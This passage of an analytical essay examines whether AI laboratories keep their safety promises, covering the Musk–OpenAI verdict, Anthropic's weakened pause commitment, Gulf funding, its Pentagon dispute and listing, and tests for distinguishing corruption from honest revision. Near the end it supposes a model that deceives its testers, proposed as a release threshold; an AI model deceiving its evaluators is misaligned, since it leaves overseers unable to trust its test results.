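The missing word is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new sentence is almost the same as the one that opens the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI wrote when it was still entirely a non-profit, and the same tax form later mentions the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The loss of the other phrase matters more. OpenAI had not been able to claim truthfully since 2019 that it was free of the need for a financial return, and the form no longer made that claim.

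### What the jury decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. The trial in Oakland, California, ended on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's plans as early as 2021, and he had three years to sue under the law, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims.

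The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk had acted in bad faith, as OpenAI argued, by trying to hire its staff for a competing business. Neither the verdict nor Musk's accusations prove whether OpenAI behaved well.

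Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date Musk learned of the plans was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware could still act if the foundation neglected its mission, but they had already accepted the terms of the conversion.

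## The record of Anthropic

Anthropic's founders were working at OpenAI when it turned to outside investors, and they later left to build a laboratory they could trust more. Few founders have known as much about how such a company can go wrong, so Anthropic is the strongest current test of whether knowing the danger helps a company avoid it.

In one week of February 2026, Anthropic gave both its critics and its defenders strong evidence. On the 24th it dropped a promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop developing models it could not make safe enough. On the 26th it refused to remove two limits on the American military's use of its models, despite the defence secretary's threat to punish it.

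### What the founders said about racing

In a 2022 interview, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic needed models close to the state of the art because researchers could not study the most serious safety problems on weaker ones. But he thought the company "shouldn't be racing ahead" or stirring up excitement about giant models. At first it acted accordingly, training the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and keeping it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

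Some people understood Amodei to have promised more than this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to him that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, similarly thought that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to go first. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' models on most standard tests, and it has released many frontier models since. Some employees later said that the company had held back for a time as a strategy but had never committed to doing so.

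Nobody has produced a document containing the promise, but two careful listeners are unlikely to have invented the same policy independently, so Amodei probably said something that sounded like a promise. Soon afterwards, he was telling investors something different. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic's fundraising documents described a plan for a model ten times as capable as the strongest at the time. In them, the company predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

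Anthropic had little revenue or power in April 2023, so success had had little time to corrupt anyone. The need for capital is a better explanation, because few investors would put billions of dollars into a company that planned to come second. Amodei may also have meant to compete at the frontier all along and have told cautious listeners what they hoped to hear.

Anthropic has kept more closely to another early statement. In March 2023 it wrote that it would act as if AI might prove very hard to control until it had good evidence otherwise, and would "sound the alarm" if the evidence turned out badly. Critics complained when Amodei said in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. But in September 2026 he publicly called for the whole field to slow down, and his head of alignment science said the company had no plan yet for superintelligence.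 Both of these later statements are fairly close to what the company had said it would do.

### Money from the Gulf

In 2024 Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi investment. The following summer Amodei told staff in a memo, which WIRED obtained in July 2025, that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He had argued in a 2024 essay that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived, and he expected people to call him a hypocrite.

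Amodei wrote that the decision would probably enrich dictators, and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also described the danger that Pfeffer and Salancik would have pointed out, that investors who might put money into future rounds would have "some soft power" even if they had no votes. He planned to take as much money as he could without conditions and "hold firm" if the investors asked for more in return. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, followed in February 2026.

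Taking the Gulf money looks more like a forced compromise than a lost commitment. Like the first founder in the dirty hands example, Amodei said what was wrong with the money while he was deciding to take it. However, he was explaining himself to employees who might object, and the public found out only because somebody leaked the memo. No evidence has emerged that the Gulf investors have asked for anything improper, though outsiders may not hear about it if they do.

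### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models that could do more harm need stronger protections against misuse and theft. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the requirements for their level. Anthropic added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

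The company weakened this promise in stages:

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How its rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not provide the protections a model's level required | Not at all, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly |
| May 2025 | Whenever it could not provide the required protections, or temporary measures that were equally good | It might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without similar protections |
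| February 2026 | If it clearly led the field with a highly capable model, or if every close rival had strong protections and its own were weaker | Their conduct decides whether Anthropic has promised to delay at all |

Suppose Anthropic has a model that it cannot make safe, and a careless rival is one month behind. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop, but the current policy does not, because Anthropic has no significant lead and its rival has no strong protections to match. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the measures the whole industry should take to keep the risk low, but adds that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

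The main reason Anthropic gives is that the total danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". This may be true, but it does not follow from competition alone. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's restraint helped against a single rival but backfired against two close ones. Several laboratories are now close together in the race, which helps Anthropic's case.

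When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and by the time such studies finished, newer models had replaced the ones they tested. The US government had also lost interest in regulation, and some of the higher levels might require security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining those levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and that decision counts in its favour.

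Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, led the revision and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined the company. Like Amodei, he thinks that rigid promises can misdirect a company's safety work. For example, he worries that Anthropic neglected more ordinary security because the old rules made it concentrate on preventing thieves from copying its models. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Meeting the security requirements by then would have meant pausing, perhaps for years, and he did not think the company should do that while others carried on.

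Karnofsky's account suggests that the revision was only partly a change of mind. The company learned from running the policy, and he says he changed his view of how hard it is to write good binding promises. But he also writes that he never wanted responsible companies to slow down while others did not. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in 2023, had called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". As with OpenAI's promise of openness, at least one of the people behind the policy had meant something narrower than the public wording.

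The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had passed a threshold for automating AI research. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that had to meet its security rules, it had changed them so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated thieves among its own staff. It said that the dangers it was worried about did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. Each change has a plausible reason, but both made compliance easier shortly before it would have become burdensome. However, Karnofsky had already been pushing for the larger, 2026 revision for about a year.

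In its first policy, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It dropped this promise in 2024 and did not mention the change in its summary of that year's revisions. Anthropic must now pay suppliers $70 billion within twelve months, so a long pause would hurt it far more than it would have in 2023.

The revision did add some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Since April its trustees have been able to request these reviews and have had to approve the reviewers. The company has also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. It used that freedom this autumn to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders now know more about the dangers than they did under the old policy,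 but the decision to stop depends much more on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

### Two limits on military use

Anthropic was working with the American military before the dispute. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). But it still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

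Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

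Amodei's position was narrower than many of his admirers assumed. In his public statement he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He refused to supply Anthropic's models for that use on safety grounds, and he also objected to surveillance of Americans. The refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI. Hours after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

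The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

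That reasoning could make it harder for other companies to set ethical limits, because a supplier may look like a risk simply for keeping the power to enforce them. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

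### Scoring Ruthenis's tests

Thane Ruthenis had committed himself to predictions about this dispute before anyone knew how it would end. They can now be compared with events up to November 2026:

| What Ruthenis described | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gives in at once | It refused and went to court |
| The government compels it by law, and most staff stay | The government punished the company but did not force it to supply Claude |
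| Anthropic seems to win, then yields to quiet pressure | It has not won, though a later settlement could still go this way |
| The government destroys it | It survived and listed its shares |
| It keeps the partnership on its own terms | The partnership ended |
| The partnership ends at great cost, but the company survives at the frontier | This happened, unless the cost was too small to count |

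None of the four results Ruthenis thought most likely has happened. What did happen is closest to one of the two results he said would improve his opinion of Anthropic, so the company has done better than his theory predicted. Whether it fully passed his test depends on what counts as "great cost".

The lost contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, equal to about thirteen days of revenue at the rate when the company signed it and about one day at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also lost other federal work and perhaps some cautious private customers, though its revenue still grew twelvefold in a year. Nobody has published a reliable total for the lost business.

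The refusal also benefited Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store within days, Axios reported. Standing up to the Pentagon probably also helped the company keep employees who had joined for ethical reasons. One participant in the discussion of Ruthenis's theory suggested more cynically that Anthropic was protecting its own power, because if it had yielded once, the government could have used the same threat to dictate how it trained its models. All this fits Ruthenis's picture of a company that makes sacrifices only when it gains from them.

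But Anthropic had to decide before it knew about the downloads. Hegseth's threat was frightening because the company's cloud suppliers also work for the Pentagon. On 27 February he announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, although the formal order that followed was narrower. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion. If its leaders had seen a 5 per cent chance of losing those suppliers, and had expected that to destroy the company, the expected loss would have been $19 billion, almost a hundred times the value of the contract. Other companies could also see that refusing might bring publicity, but OpenAI, Google and several more accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, so most executives evidently did not expect refusal to be more profitable.

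The refusal is therefore good evidence of commitment, and the later benefits weaken it only a little. But it is evidence about a particular kind of commitment, since Anthropic risked money and government favour to keep two specific limits that its staff and the public could easily understand. In the same week it gave up a promise that might have forced it to stop building better models. Ruthenis's theory had predicted that laboratories would discard such promises, so it was right about one of the two decisions. The six-week training delay this autumn is the best sign that Anthropic will also give up some speed, but six weeks is far less than the years that Karnofsky thought the old rules might have required.

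During the dispute, Ruthenis wrote that it had already changed his view somewhat, but he still expected Anthropic to give way. He does not seem to have published a verdict since. Days after the refusal, the physicist Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

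### The listing and the break with former allies

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to NPR, it raised a record $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale. Each of the seven founders owns shares worth more than $20 billion. The company's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though many must have far less. They could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

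Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if a safety decision hurt profits, the share price would now move and investors would then press the company to change course. The political scientist Sarah Kreps expected so many new multimillionaires to "raise the temperature and egos" inside the company.

Amodei replied to such worries before ringing the opening bell. He promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He made no exception for when a rival was close behind. Taken literally, this was much the same promise the company had removed from its written policy nine months earlier, when it said it could not commit to such restraint alone. Investors and employees can cite the speech, but it sets up none of the procedures that the old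 policy did.

On the same day, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One of the speakers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company in September. Nolan describes the protest as part of a wider break between Anthropic and the AI safety community. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

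Critics had been complaining about Anthropic for years, and some of their complaints concerned honesty more than speed. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state act against careless developers before they caused a disaster. The legislators made most of the changes it wanted. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but the company did not formally endorse the bill, and the governor vetoed it. At the time, Anthropic told its critics that nobody yet knew which precautions worked well enough to make them compulsory. It endorsed a milder law, SB 53, the following year.

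Like OpenAI, Anthropic asked some departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and corrected the practice only after outsiders had found out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the agreements public in July 2024, two months after the news about OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He added that former staff were free to say they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a former employee, said his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ruled out agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

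Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic had set out to show that a company could "build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. The listing proved that it could succeed commercially, but its former allies disagree with it about whether it builds carefully enough, and some of them would make the same criticism of any company at the frontier. Adler's remark does not imply that Anthropic's staff have become worse people, because a laboratory that was sincere, skilled and slightly ahead of its rivals could be the most likely to cause a catastrophe by reaching the dangerous stage first.

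## How to tell corruption from an honest change of mind

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Its critics and defenders mostly agree about what it did, but they judge it differently. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was mainly about "learning from design flaws and making improvements". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it a broken promise that would make the company's future promises harder to trust. In most disputes about corruption, people eventually disagree about whether the same act shows learning or decay. Five questions can help decide which it is, though a clever or lucky company could do well on any one of them without deserving to.

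### Do the changes nearly always favour the company?

Someone who changes her rules only because she is learning should sometimes find that they were too lax. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven AI companies' published safety rules. Just over 300 existing commitments changed in substance. About 75 per cent of those became weaker, disappeared, or moved to a companion document or a list of recommendations.

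| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes its own account did not fully identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (two revisions) | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI (one) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind (two) | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta (one) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft (one) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI (four) | 43 | 23 | 22 | It published no account |

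The table leaves out the South Korean company Naver, which has published only a summary of its first version. The companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a tightening, weakenings fall to 48 per cent of the changes. Zhu used Anthropic's model Claude for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact counts could change.

Counting how often a company loosens or tightens its rules can mislead, because a company whose first rules were too strict would mostly loosen them even if it was learning honestly. Karnofsky says that the early requirements came from abstract ideas about what would make the risk low, and that he expected companies to object to any they could not meet. Counting also gives a promise to pause the same weight as a minor reporting duty.

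Researchers find motivated reasoning hard to isolate even in experiments, because people with different starting beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same news. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by first asking people for an estimate, on a topic such as crime, that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying it was one or the other and judged whether to trust the source. Neither message gave them an honest reason to trust or distrust its source, but their politics still affected whom they trusted. Nobody seems to have recorded such estimates from the heads of AI laboratories before showing them a safety report.

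### Did it state the conditions for change beforehand?

Scientists often publish a plan before they see their data, so they cannot quietly choose the analysis that gives the result they want. According to *Best Laid Plans*, psychologists seldom follow these plans perfectly and usually report their departures unsystematically or not at all. But *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that a departure can make a test stronger as well as weaker, for example by correcting an error in the plan. Similarly, a laboratory that departs from its safety rules deserves suspicion mainly if a dangerous model could pass the new rules more easily.

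In 2023 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested an exception that companies could write into their policies. A company could continue if careless rivals pressed ahead, but it should tell its employees, board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy instead of using the exception.

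Karnofsky thought using the exception would achieve little while the evidence of danger was inconclusive. He may be right, but rewriting the policy also spared Anthropic an embarrassing public admission.

Nobody can list every good reason for a change in advance, and a company can pass this test with a condition so broad that it would excuse any change. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but outsiders could not tell from that when it would do so. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe any criteria that would lead them to update their safety frameworks, but sets no standard for how specific the criteria must be.

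### Did it announce the change, with reasons, before it needed it?

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promise, because he thinks the alternative was to change the policy silently just before a release. He still thinks the company should face consequences for breaking the promise. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last possible moment would have set a worse example for other companies.

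Early notice is less useful if it leaves out the changes that matter. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their changes omitted or only vaguely described 70 per cent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but it also removed the example of a doubling from a threshold for how much a model could speed up research. OpenAI had committed to giving outside researchers and governments access, but it made this optional and did not list the change. Anthropic explained its February revision at length but did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

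These omissions need not be deliberate, since the people who write such accounts may just be proud of the new measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also points out that a company may change its public text without changing what it does, or the reverse. It describes this uncertainty as most troubling near an important release. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made a complaint of this kind when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus.

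A company can write an excellent explanation for a bad change, and it can easily announce the change six months early. But an honest company may discover a fault in its rules a week before a launch. Complying with California's law does not settle whether a change was honest, because the law gives companies 30 days after a material change to publish their reasons.

### Has it ever paid a high price?

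Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest recent sacrifice by an AI laboratory. Another may be under way. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. How much Anthropic gives up will depend on how long the pause lasts and what rivals release in the meantime. At least one critic has said in advance what would change his mind. In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so.

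A company that makes a sacrifice to keep one commitment may still abandon another, as Anthropic did in the week of its refusal, or later drop the same one, as Google did with its ban on weapons. The people who made the sacrifice may also have left. Some companies have never had to give up much to keep a commitment, so their clean records are not evidence either way.

### Would the earlier self, given today's evidence, have agreed?

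This question is closest to the definition of moral corruption, because it asks whether better reasons would have been enough to produce the change. Karnofsky does fairly well on it, since he says he never wanted responsible companies to slow down unilaterally.

Other people at Anthropic seem to have believed something different. Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Oliver Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has since written that staff made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. People in an organisation can therefore understand the same commitment differently,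 and its leaders can choose to remember the understanding that supports their current view.

Memory is unreliable even when nobody is deliberately distorting it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, participants debated how much people's recollections could show about what Yudkowsky had once thought of the policy. One listed difficulties including hearsay, hindsight bias and selective reporting. Emails and dated memos are better evidence, as OpenAI's correspondence from 2016 showed.

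Former colleagues who started with the same beliefs and left before their shares were worth much can also help judge whether a change of mind was honest. But many left because they disagreed, so they are a biased sample too. Gradual change is harder to judge, because a founder might accept each year's small step even though she would have rejected the total change if she had seen it at the start.

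### Why people with the same facts disagree

An example with invented figures shows how the evidence combines. Suppose an observer first thinks that corruption and honest learning are equally likely to explain a company's record. She thinks a corrupted company would loosen each rule with probability 0.9, and an honest learner with probability 0.6. The company then loosens five rules. Each loosening multiplies the odds of corruption by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so all five raise the odds from even to about 7.6 to 1.

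The company also makes one costly refusal. She gives this a probability of 0.05 under corruption and 0.30 under honest learning, so the refusal divides the odds of corruption by 6. That leaves odds of about 1.27 to 1, or a 56 per cent chance of corruption.

This calculation treats the five changes as separate pieces of evidence. If they all followed from a single decision, they should count as one. The odds of corruption are then 1.5 to 6, a chance of only 20 per cent. How the changes are counted matters even more with real records. Zhu counted 56 weakened commitments in Anthropic's February revision, and treating each as separate would multiply the odds by about seven billion, which is absurd for one document.

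A second observer might think that the refusal was good publicity, and that a corrupted company would have made it with a probability of 0.20. The two of them could reach any of these chances of corruption:

| Probability of the refusal (corruption, learning) | Five separate changes | One cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.30 | 56% | 20% |
| 0.20, 0.30 | 84% | 50% |

People also differ in how much they suspect corruption before seeing the evidence. Someone who began at 20 per cent, and otherwise agreed with the first observer, would finish at 24 per cent instead of 56.

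The comparison also leaves out explanations other than corruption and honest learning, such as forced compromise. A company forced to compromise might loosen rules as readily as a corrupted one but make a costly refusal as often as an honest learner. If all three explanations start out equally likely, forced compromise ends up the most likely at 77 per cent, with corruption at 13 per cent and honest learning at 10 per cent.

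Mowshowitz thinks people's opinions of Anthropic depend on which parts of its conduct they care about most and what they think would be sufficient. So two people could agree that its leaders are honest and still disagree about whether their precautions are good enough.

### Which cases people remember

After the revision, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had broken every promise to later do something expensive for safety. He made one exception for Demis Hassabis, who he said had turned down higher offers for DeepMind because Google promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky may be right about the largest promises, but broken promises are much easier to remember than kept ones.

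Few people outside Anthropic will have noticed, for instance, that in October 2026 it finished building a system to find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027. Keeping this promise required much less sacrifice than a pause would, so it hardly refutes Yudkowsky, but a fair count of kept promises would include it.

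Abandoned missions make better stories than kept ones. Suppose 30 out of 100 mission-led companies abandon their missions, and writers cover half of those 30 but only a tenth of the other 70. Readers would then hear about 15 companies that abandoned their missions and seven that kept them, and might conclude that about two thirds of such companies abandon theirs.

Organisations that refused to compromise may be missing from the record because they closed. Suppose 20 laboratories start with the same ideals. Ten refuse to compromise, and eight of those close for lack of money. The other ten compromise, and two of them close. Eight of the ten survivors have compromised, although only half of the original 20 did. Someone who studied only the survivors would overestimate how often laboratories compromise, and would not see that most of those that refused had closed.

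Researchers can reduce both biases by choosing cases before they know how those cases ended. Bernstein did something like this when he studied companies that had applied to list their shares, including those that withdrew. Von Braun, Rotblat and Altman attract biographers because their stories are dramatic. Researchers can learn from these cases how people keep or lose a commitment, but not how often each outcome happens.

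### What a laboratory could publish now

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their commitments and say whether each one strengthens or weakens them. A marked-up copy of the old text also helps. Anthropic has published one with each of the four revisions it has made to its policy since February. But it has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, which would cost almost nothing to keep online, so nobody outside the company can check the changes it lists there.

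The order of events also matters. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a way for scientists to record each change to a research plan as they make it, so that readers can check when they made it. A laboratory could similarly file every change to a safety test with an outside body, and the record would show whether the change came before or after the results.

Anthropic's roadmap page is a useful model for recording goals because it preserves the original wording, the deadline and how confident the company was of success. It would reveal more about the company's motives if it also covered commitments that require sacrifice, such as how long a delay the company would accept. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's new documents but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders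 with access similar to an employee's, who could check some of the self-reported claims.

Some plans may be too sensitive to publish. Karnofsky has a private document about when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. He could publish a digital fingerprint of it today, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if the text changed. If he later released the document, readers could confirm that he had not rewritten it to fit what the company had done.

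Companies have a legal reason to stay vague. California's law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about their compliance, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting honest forecasts that turn out wrong.

A useful forecast could be short. For example, a laboratory might write in December 2026 that it would hold back any model that deceived its testers in more than 1 per cent of trials, even if a rival was a month behind. It could also give a 30 per cent chance of this happening by 2028, and name the evidence that would persuade it to drop the rule. If it released such a model in 2028, outsiders could compare its reasons with the ones it had said it would accept.
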